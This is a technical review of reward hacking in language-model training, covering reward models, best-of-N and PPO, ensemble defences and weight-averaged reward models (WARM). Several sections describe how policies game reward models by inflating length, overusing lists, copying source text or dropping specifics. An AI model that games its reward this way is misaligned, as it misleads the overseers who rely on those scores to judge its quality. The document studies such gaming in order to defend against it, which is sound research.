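# Weight-averaged and information-bottleneck reward models as defences against reward hacking

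## Reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would prefer that response. Developers train it on comparisons of responses by humans or other AI systems. They then use its scores in place of fresh human judgements, which cost too much to collect for every response a model produces in training. The policy is the model that developers train or sample to earn high scores. Sometimes a policy earns them in ways its designers would not endorse, for example by padding its answers or overusing a format that the reward model happens to score highly. Researchers call this reward hacking. They can measure it as over-optimisation, where past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

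The usual remedy for over-optimisation is to constrain the policy, but two proposals change the reward model instead. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models to form one. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the reward model score each response using a compressed representation of it.

### Learning from pairs

The training data are pairs. For each prompt x, a labeller compares two responses and marks one as better (y⁺) and the other as worse (y⁻). The reward model usually begins as a copy of the SFT model, which is the language model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y). To turn such numbers into predictions about comparisons, developers borrow a model of paired contests that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

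P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over the dataset, of the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

When a reward model scores the response that the labeller preferred three points above the other, the pair adds only 0.05 to the loss. If the label is wrong and favours the lower-scored response, the same gap adds 3.05, and the gradient is about twenty times as large. A modest number of wrong labels can therefore considerably influence a reward model.

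The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves it unchanged, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* Raw scores from two reward models are therefore not on a common scale unless developers put them there, which matters for combining several models.

### Two ways to use the score

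The simpler method is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This requires no retraining, but each answer takes N generations.

In reinforcement learning, developers change the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Thousands of such steps can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers normally subtract a charge for the distance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the adjusted reward as

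reward = r(x, y) − β log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) )

where p is the policy's probability of giving the response, p₀ is the initial model's probability, and β sets the price. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the initial model to give a certain answer, the charge is 2.3β. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and the charge is the KL penalty. It is a blunt instrument. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, it does nothing about the reward model's errors, and it taxes good departures from the SFT model along with bad ones.

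Best-of-N also shifts the distribution of answers, and a short formula gives the size of the shift:

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. The formula follows from ranking all possible responses from 0 (worst score) to 1 (best). The rank u of a single random response is spread evenly over that range. The rank of the best of N responses has density N·u^(N−1), and the average log of that density is log N − (N−1)/N. For N = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.88, or about 1.2 nats. For N = 1000 it is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, so multiplying the number of samples by 125 adds less than five nats.

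*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the N samples almost never contain a repeat, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for yes-or-no questions.

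### Measuring over-optimisation

To see answers get worse, a researcher needs a measure of quality other than the score being optimised. Human ratings are the natural choice, but drawing a smooth curve takes a very large number of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score, which was not used to train the policy.

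The typical curve has a hump. As KL grows, proxy and gold scores first climb together; then the gold score flattens and falls while the proxy score goes on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-N fitted

R = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it fitted R = d(α − β log d). (This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the price in the KL penalty.) In both, α describes the early gain and β the damage that accumulates later. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance a policy can travel before the gold score turns down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it held.

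Larger proxies had smaller β, and more training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons reward models of every size performed close to chance. Policy size had little effect on the point at which the gold score peaked. The KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier, as early stopping would, but did not improve it at any given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. Coste and colleagues found a compatible result in a similar set-up with open models. With a single reward model, a penalty large enough to eliminate over-optimisation also kept the gold score significantly below what was achievable.

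KL divergence is a fair basis for comparison only within one optimisation method, because reinforcement learning produces a far larger divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with 12,500 samples per prompt reached 8.4 nats, while PPO runs ranged up to 150 nats and occasionally beyond.

The simulation probably understates over-optimisation for two reasons, and this affects the results for every defence tested in it. Gold and proxy are both reward models, often with similar origins, and a flaw they share never appears as a falling gold score. The simulation also doesn't measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

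Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much the amount of preference data limits what optimisation can achieve. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since the 500-fold increase from the smallest dataset to the largest raises √(log M) by only 40%. They also proved, for an idealised setting where the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, that the gain over the starting policy can grow no faster than the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller. This limit holds however the developer fits the reward model. If the idealisation is roughly right, a better reward model can bring a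 policy closer to the limit set by the data but cannot take it past that limit.

The hump is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which scores every response wrongly but ranks them all correctly and so does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation moves towards. The hump can also occur without a Bradley-Terry reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The gold score on a medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

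### Where learned reward models remain in use

Automatic checkers now supply the reward wherever a program can verify the answer, by matching a maths answer or running code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, advises developers to make tasks checkable where possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly is not. Learned reward models are still used for such tasks. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's family of models, describes a single training stage that combines rule-based rewards, a language model that grades responses against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models alongside code execution and ground-truth maths rewards, and its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach to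 post-training but does not discuss the reward models in detail. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes checkers for logic and code, a language-model judge with a rubric for research reports, and, for other uncheckable tasks, a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. Learned reward models can also score checkable tasks. In the experiments of *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a single learned reward model scored both maths and chat prompts, and the policy kept its maths gains while adding most of the open-ended ones. Under the classification in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), WARM and InfoRM are discriminative reward models, which output only a number, rather than generative ones, which give their judgement as text.

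### Why the gold score falls

One cause of over-optimisation is distribution shift. A reward model learns from a fixed set of responses but must then score different ones, and the difference grows with every step of reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, which does no harm until the policy produces answers longer than any in the data. Ramé and colleagues add that reward models can give more extreme scores to unfamiliar responses. When those scores are high, they move the policy further from the training data, so the shift reinforces itself.

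A second problem is that labels are unreliable. Labellers get tired, misunderstand the task, or rely on easy cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. Ramé and colleagues cite 72.6% agreement among the labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement at 60–75%, so they flipped 25% of the labels in some of their simulations, and Miao and colleagues adopted this practice.

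Gao and colleagues worked out a simple case in which the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both the gold score and the noise normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for luck. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, half of any apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind therefore shrinks the gains but cannot explain a fall in the gold score. The labels in their own experiments contained no random errors, yet the gold score still fell, which they attribute mainly to distribution shift. Noise does make the problem worse. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, a standard reward model became markedly less stable once a quarter of its labels were wrong. Systematic errors are probably worse than random ones, because a labeller who habitually picks the longer answer teaches the reward model a rule that a policy can exploit.

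The third cause, which would remain even with perfect labels, is that a preference dataset rarely singles out one scoring rule. Eisenstein and colleagues showed this for several tasks and model sizes by pretraining five copies of T5, a Google language model, that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuning each copy five times on the same preferences. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models built from different pretrained copies each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, and disagreement grew as reinforcement learning changed the policy. Miao and colleagues describe the same problem as reward misgeneralisation, in which the reward model relies on spurious features, properties such as length that accompany preferred answers without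 making them good. Accuracy on held-out data cannot reveal this reliance, because the spurious features still accompany good answers in those data.

An ensemble combines the scores that several reward models give each response, so that a mistake made by only one of them has less effect. Weight averaging merges the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one of them and is meant to keep what the separate training runs learned in common. An information bottleneck penalises a single reward model during training for using any information about a response that does not help predict the preference.

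## Ensembles of reward models

Ensembles are the older defence against over-optimisation, and WARM and InfoRM have to be judged against them. An ensemble relies on its individual reward models making different mistakes. If every model overrates a bad response, the combined score will also be too high.

### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose that k reward models give a response the scores r₁, r₂, …, r_k. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning these into a single reward:

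- Mean: R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k
- Worst-case optimisation (WCO): R = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_k)
- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO): R = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Averaging reduces one member's error but does not remove it. If one member of five overrates a response by ten points, the mean still rises by two, and a policy can keep exploiting that member. Under WCO, the combined score is too high only if every member's score is too high, but a single member that underrates a good response can make the combined score too low. UWO uses all the scores but penalises responses on which they diverge.

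The rules can disagree about which response is best. In this invented example, four reward models score three responses to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum (WCO) | Variance | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 13 | **4.0** | 1 | 27 | −9.5 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 6 | 3.0 | **2** | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 | **2.1** |

The mean selects A because of one extreme score. A policy finds this kind of response when it exploits a faulty reward model. WCO selects B, and UWO selects C, on which three members agree closely and the fourth differs only slightly.

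A higher score from one ensemble member can lower the UWO score. In the example, if the fourth member had given B a 2 instead of a 6, B's UWO score would have been 2.0 instead of 1.5. Raising a member's score has this effect whenever the score is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean (one point, in this case). The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a value of λ that works for one set of reward models may not suit another. Some later work avoids this dependence on scale by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead.

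WCO and UWO also require the members' scores to be on a common scale, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide because it leaves an arbitrary constant in each member's scores for a prompt. These constants do not affect how the mean ranks the responses, but they can cause the minimum to come from the same low-scoring member every time, so that the ensemble behaves like a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss, 0.01 × ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )², which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

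### Results in the gold-score simulation

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in 2023, in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and were all built from Pythia, a family of open models made for research. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers ran the experiments once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped.

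Under best-of-N with the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules ended with a gold score about 30% above the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% above it when they were noisy. WCO and UWO showed no over-optimisation even at 12,500 samples per prompt, but the mean did over-optimise when the labels were noisy. Percentage differences in gold score are hard to interpret because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so win rates are a clearer measure. With noisy labels, the response chosen under UWO had a higher gold score than a single reward model's choice on 58% of prompts for the 44-million-parameter proxies and 74% for the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies.

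Under PPO without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which caused the loss of gold score described earlier. The ensembles with the small penalty remained stable in an extended run of 10,000 PPO steps.

The choice of rule mattered more under PPO than under best-of-N. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, policies trained on the mean beat those trained on single reward models only 51% of the time, compared with 59% for UWO. Disagreement between the ensemble's members may explain the difference. When the policy optimised the mean with noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training, so the policy was moving towards responses on which they disagreed more. Under UWO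 with λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%.

Adding a fourth member to the ensemble improved results noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. Coste and colleagues also found that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons did not predict how well it would resist over-optimisation. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss was not over-optimised, while others with lower losses were. A developer therefore cannot rely on held-out loss to pick the safest of several reward models, which is a practical reason to use them together.

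Sample answers give some idea of what a higher gold score meant in practice. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO on a single reward model wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport "a major hub". The policy trained with UWO on an ensemble gave a shorter, less repetitive answer, but wrongly placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south.

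### What makes members differ

Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model may inherit the same weaknesses. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by grouping the T5 reward models described earlier into two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a pretrain ensemble, each member starts from a different pretrained model. In a finetune ensemble, all members start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the seed for the final stage of training, as in Coste and colleagues' work. People provided the preference labels.

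They first measured how highly other reward models scored the responses that one reward model ranked best. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models (3 billion parameters) gave an average response a score of 0.67. When one of them picked the best of 64 responses, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretrained copy gave those picks 2.63, and reward models from other copies gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when the scoring model came from a different pretrained copy, but only about a tenth when it came from the same one. During reinforcement learning, disagreement among the reward models grew most when the KL penalty was weak.

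The pretrain ensembles also produced better answers. A larger T5 reward model rated the best of 64 summaries above the SFT model's own summary in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90.0% with a pretrain ensemble. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. On a dialogue task with 32 samples, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

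Ensembles of the smallest reward models (220 million parameters) gave a limited benefit under reinforcement learning. On the dialogue task, halving the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 let the policy move further from the SFT model. The score from the larger reward model then fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with a finetune ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretrain ensemble. The pretrain ensemble's score fell far less, but it too had passed its peak. At 3 billion parameters, both kinds of ensemble were still improving at the weakest penalty tried, 0.01. These scores may make the ensembles look better than they are, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues scored the outputs with PaLM 2, a general Google language model, they found more reward hacking.

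The two 2023 studies differ on the best rule for combining the members' scores. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and more cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summarisation task. Most of Coste and colleagues' proxy reward models were smaller still, and many were trained on deliberately corrupted labels. Cautious rules probably help when the members are weak and erratic, but do slightly worse than the mean otherwise.

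### Hacks that fooled every member

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained policies' answers with the preference data and found five habits that pretrain ensembles had failed to prevent:

- On the dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly half, for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the preference data the share was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
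- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Labellers had favoured slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to that length.
- The same summaries copied more. The longest stretch of text they shared with the original post also doubled, again from a slight preference in the data.
- On a news task that rewarded factual consistency with the article, summaries became much shorter.
- Those news summaries also dropped numbers, and so became less specific.

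A news summary that makes fewer claims is likely to contain fewer errors, so every reward model trained to detect factual errors will score it well. On that task, ensembles barely improved on single reward models, and pretraining the members separately made little difference. The lists are more troubling because several reward models learned to reward them even though the labels did not favour them.

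These are shared errors, mistakes that every member makes on the same responses, and no rule for combining scores can detect them. Members tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, where each learns something slightly different from the training data. A heavily optimised policy can move well beyond that boundary and produce responses unlike any in the data, on which all the members may extrapolate in the same way. Their scores then agree closely, so UWO applies almost no penalty. In an earlier experiment, summarised in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving (2022) found that disagreement within an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to the models' actual error. They attributed this partly to the members' common origin in one language model.

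### Cost and cheaper versions

An ensemble of k reward models takes k times as much training, memory and scoring time as a single model. Giving each model its own pretraining seed multiplies the pretraining compute by k as well, which is feasible for a 3-billion-parameter T5 but hardly for a leading language model. Even a finetune ensemble can be too large. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not run PPO with three separate reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama, because all three had to be in memory at once.

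They compared two ways to reduce the number of parameters in an ensemble of k reward models. If the main body of a reward model has M parameters and its final scoring layer, or head, has L, a full ensemble needs k(M + L). In the first method, the members share one body and have separate heads, which takes M + kL parameters. The second method also gives each member low-rank adapters. Each adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product adjusts a large weight matrix that itself stays fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million parameters, a rank-8 adapter has only 65,536. If each member's adapters have A parameters, the total is M + kL + kA. Adapters save memory more than scoring time, because they alter the computation inside the shared body and every member must still process the response. Separate heads alone need only one pass through the body.

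The three-member adapter ensemble matched the full ensemble under best-of-N and gave the best results of the options that could run under PPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, the PPO policies averaged 4.35 with adapters and 4.20 with separate heads, a gap not much wider than the margins of error. The adapters worked only after Zhang and colleagues had trained the shared body on part of the preference data. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward did no better than using the mean alone.

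Separate heads on a shared model did well in a more direct test of over-optimisation. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three heads and used the lowest of their scores. A PPO policy trained this way scored about as well on a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model as one trained with three separate reward models. The shared model needed one pass through the training data, while each separate model had three. However, the separate models were a finetune ensemble, so the result doesn't show that heads on one body can replace members with different pretraining.

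Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to make the LoRA adapters in an ensemble differ from one another. They stacked the adapters' matrices and added a loss term that favours a large nuclear norm (the sum of the stack's singular values), which is greater when the adapters point in different directions. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, an ensemble of five such adapters reached 72.0% accuracy on held-out comparisons, compared with 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 68.5% for a single fully trained reward model. The ensemble trained only 1.25% as many parameters as the full model has. On a smaller model, the ensemble's gain was only 0.3 points, with or without the diversity term.

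The diversity term had a clearer effect on how well disagreement signals over-optimisation. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose sharply early in reinforcement learning, while the gold score was still good, so it could not distinguish good policies from over-optimised ones. With diverse adapters, it rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. Even then, a policy trained on the mean score over-optimised heavily, and this stopped only when Zhai and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation from the reward. They acknowledge that this penalty can also discourage good but unfamiliar responses.

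### Tests since 2025

The studies from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now small and old. Later papers have mostly used ensembles as baselines for new methods, with less favourable results. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against four-member ensembles under WCO and UWO, with proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a gold model built on Llama 3. Over-optimisation still occurred. They also sorted the policy's responses by whether they contained any token (a word or part of a word) that would be out of place in the preference data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when there were no such tokens, and on 58.1%, not far above chance, when there were. Responses with out-of-place tokens became more common during training. Dai and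 colleagues got higher gold scores by penalising these tokens directly.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) compared four-member ensembles under all three rules with a single reward model made by training several specialised sub-networks and merging them. The merged model generally had the higher gold score during PPO. The reward models were weak, though. On one set of human comparisons about helpfulness, a single standard model was right 44.6% of the time, the ensembles about 55% and the best merged model 57.6%, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) kept a single ordinary reward model and changed the policy's training instead. Its method gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model's final layer would reverse whether the response is judged better or worse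 than the others to the same prompt. With Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, it beat a UWO ensemble in most settings. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, so these margins may overstate the ensembles' weakness. Poor tuning is less likely to explain why over-optimisation continues with ensembles, since Eisenstein and colleagues had found the same.

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help if developers kept collecting new preferences as the policy changed. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of gathering preferences on the latest policy's responses, training a new reward model and optimising the policy again. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores from all rounds gave no significant gain over using the newest reward model. Training one reward model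 on the preferences from all rounds did better than either. With 160 million parameters, using the mean or the minimum score worked substantially better, and by the fourth round both came close to the single model trained on all the data. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

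## How the weights of several reward models are averaged

WARM averages each parameter, or weight, across several reward models trained from a common starting point, which avoids the extra computation of running an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues developed the method at Google DeepMind and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using preference labels from a large language model instead of people.

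### The procedure

WARM has four steps:

1. Start from one SFT model. Ramé and colleagues used a small version of Google's PaLM and fine-tuned it on the summaries that the labeller had preferred.
2. Attach a scoring layer and train that layer alone, with the rest of the model frozen. This is called linear probing.
3. Make M copies and fine-tune all the parameters of each on the same preference data. The runs see the data in different orders. They also differ in learning rate (one of three values between 0.00001 and 0.0001) and in dropout, the share of internal signals that training switches off at random (5% or 10%).
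4. Average the results: φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M, where φᵢ is the full list of parameters from run i. If one parameter ends at 0.20, 0.26 and 0.29 in three runs, its value in the averaged model is 0.25.

The averaged model needs no further training and scores responses like any other reward model.

Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models for 10,000 steps each, ranked them by accuracy and averaged the best two, six or all ten. Adding models from best to worst worked reliably when they compared it with random and reversed orders. They measured accuracy on labelled comparisons of summaries written by policies the same size as the one they later trained. A developer without such data would have to rank the models on ordinary held-out comparisons, which predict behaviour under distribution shift less well.

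Linear probing comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022). A new scoring layer normally starts with random values, and while it learns, fine-tuning also changes the layers beneath it. This alters their features (the internal measurements they pass upwards) mainly for inputs like the training data. The scoring layer then fits the altered features and misjudges unfamiliar inputs, whose features have changed less. In ten tests of distribution shift on images, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 59% accuracy on the shifted images, compared with 66% for training only the final layer (linear probing). Probing first and then fine-tuning scored about ten points higher than fine-tuning alone and changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

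Smaller weight movements also help WARM by keeping the weights from separate runs close enough to average. In slides on the method, Ramé and colleagues report that averaging weights consistently matched or beat averaging scores, except when they left out linear probing.

### Why the averaged model works at all

Averaging the weights of two neural networks can easily produce a useless network, because networks that do the same job may have their units arranged differently. In an invented example, two reward models each have two internal units. In model A, the first unit measures a summary's relevance and has an output weight of +1, while the second measures repetition and has an output weight of −1. Model B has the same units in the opposite order. Both models score any given summary identically, but averaging their output weights gives zero for both units, so the averaged model scores every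 summary at zero.

WARM therefore depends on a property called linear mode connectivity. Let Acc(φ) be a reward model's pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred response at least as high as the other. Two reward models with parameters φ₁ and φ₂ are linearly connected if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

Acc( (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ ) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(φ₁) + λ·Acc(φ₂)

The left side is the accuracy of a model whose weights lie on the straight line between those of the two models, and the right side is the average of their accuracies in the same proportions. If the two models are 76% and 75% accurate, the condition requires the model halfway between them to be at least 75.5% accurate. It rules out a collapse like the one in the example, but it does not guarantee that the averaged model will be more accurate than the better of the two.

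Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed how much the property depends on shared training. They trained pairs of image classifiers from identical random starting weights, varying only the order of the data and the random alterations made to the images. For all but the smallest network, error along the line between the pair's weights rose to the level of random guessing. The pairs became connectable if they shared an initial period of training before splitting. This period was 3% of the full run for a small network and 20% for a larger one trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

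Pretraining can serve as the common period. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no drop in performance between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear drops between networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks' parameters were also closer together, with a distance of 178 on a set of clip-art images, compared with 822 for the networks trained from scratch. A plausible explanation is that pretraining determines what each unit does, and fine-tuning is too brief to rearrange these roles.

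Shared pretraining isn't always enough to make text models suitable for averaging. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied text classifiers for three tasks, including judging whether two questions mean the same thing. For some pairs fine-tuned from shared pretraining, loss rose sharply along the straight line between their weights. The classifiers fell into clusters that generalised in different ways, and only those in the same cluster were connected, meaning that no such rise separated them. Developers should therefore check that their reward models are connected before averaging them. The finding also suggests that models may average well partly because they rely on the same rules of thumb, including bad ones.

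### From single runs to separate ones

Weight averaging is much older than reward models. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) revived it for neural networks as stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from different points in one training run. With a high learning rate, training circles a region of good solutions without settling in the middle, and the average lands nearer the centre. In one experiment, the individual networks were about 65% accurate, while the network with their averaged weights was 81.7% accurate.

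In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of models from separate fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, 72 times with different settings, then added models to the average one by one, keeping each only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall. The averaged model was 81.0% accurate on ImageNet and 50.8% on distribution-shifted versions of it, compared with 80.4% and 47.8% for the best single model. An ensemble of all the models scored 81.2% and 50.8%, so the averaged model nearly matched it while running only one network. Gains on text classification were smaller.

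*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method, DiWA, to distribution shift and analysed when the method should help. WARM extends this work to reward models.

### Diversity against connectivity

Averaging identical models achieves nothing, while models that differ too much cannot be averaged. The DiWA analysis expresses this tension in a formula for the expected squared error of an average of M models:

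error = bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance + locality term

Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much one run's prediction differs from that average, and covariance measures how much two runs' predictions differ from it in the same direction. The locality term grows with the square of the distance between the models' parameters. Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5. Averaging six models reduces the combined contribution of variance and covariance from 1 to 0.58, but adding more models can never bring it below 0.5. More varied runs lower the covariance, but they also tend to move the parameters apart, which increases the locality term. Averaging does not reduce bias, so mistakes common to all runs remain.

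The training runs can differ only mildly. In the DiWA experiments of Ramé and colleagues, an averaged model could do worse than the models that went into it when the training settings were extreme or the final layers started from different values. Wortsman and colleagues also saw barriers mainly at high learning rates. WARM therefore draws its settings from a narrow range and starts every run with the same probed scoring layer.

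WARM also tests another source of variety, which is to start the reward models from different checkpoints (saved copies) taken after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, rather than all from the finished SFT model. The method is called Baklava, after the diamond-shaped pastry, because the training paths form a diamond when drawn as a diagram, spreading out from one pretrained model and meeting again in the average. The checkpoints come from a run that the developer needs anyway, so they require no extra training. Very early checkpoints are unsuitable because they sharply reduce the accuracy of the reward models built on them.

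Averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run, as in stochastic weight averaging, takes less training compute than averaging models from separate runs. Ramé and colleagues found that it also gave lower accuracy, because early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones too similar. In the DiWA experiments on images, averages from one run at first matched averages from separate runs but gradually fell behind as the number of checkpoints grew to 60.

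Weight averaging needs models that are linearly connected, which rules out different pretraining, the kind of variety that helped ensembles most. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that simple averaging requires identical architectures with matching parameters, and that models without a shared starting point first need their internal units aligned. However, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that independently trained networks can be linearly connected without alignment if they are wide enough and their outputs are suitably rescaled. If that held for separately pretrained language models, weight averaging could use the same variety as the best ensembles.

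### Why it resembles averaging scores

When the models are close together, averaging their weights gives almost the same scores as averaging their outputs. Let φ̄ be the mean of the parameters and Δᵢ = φᵢ − φ̄ the distance of model i from it. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates each model's score for a given response by a straight-line extension from the mean:

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄) · Δᵢ

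Here ∇r(φ̄) is the gradient, which describes how the score changes with each parameter. The ensemble's score is the mean of the models' scores r(φᵢ). Since the Δᵢ add up to zero, the gradient terms cancel in this mean, leaving approximately r(φ̄), the score of the weight-averaged model. The approximation error shrinks with the square of the distance between the models, whereas the disagreement between individual models shrinks only in proportion to the distance.

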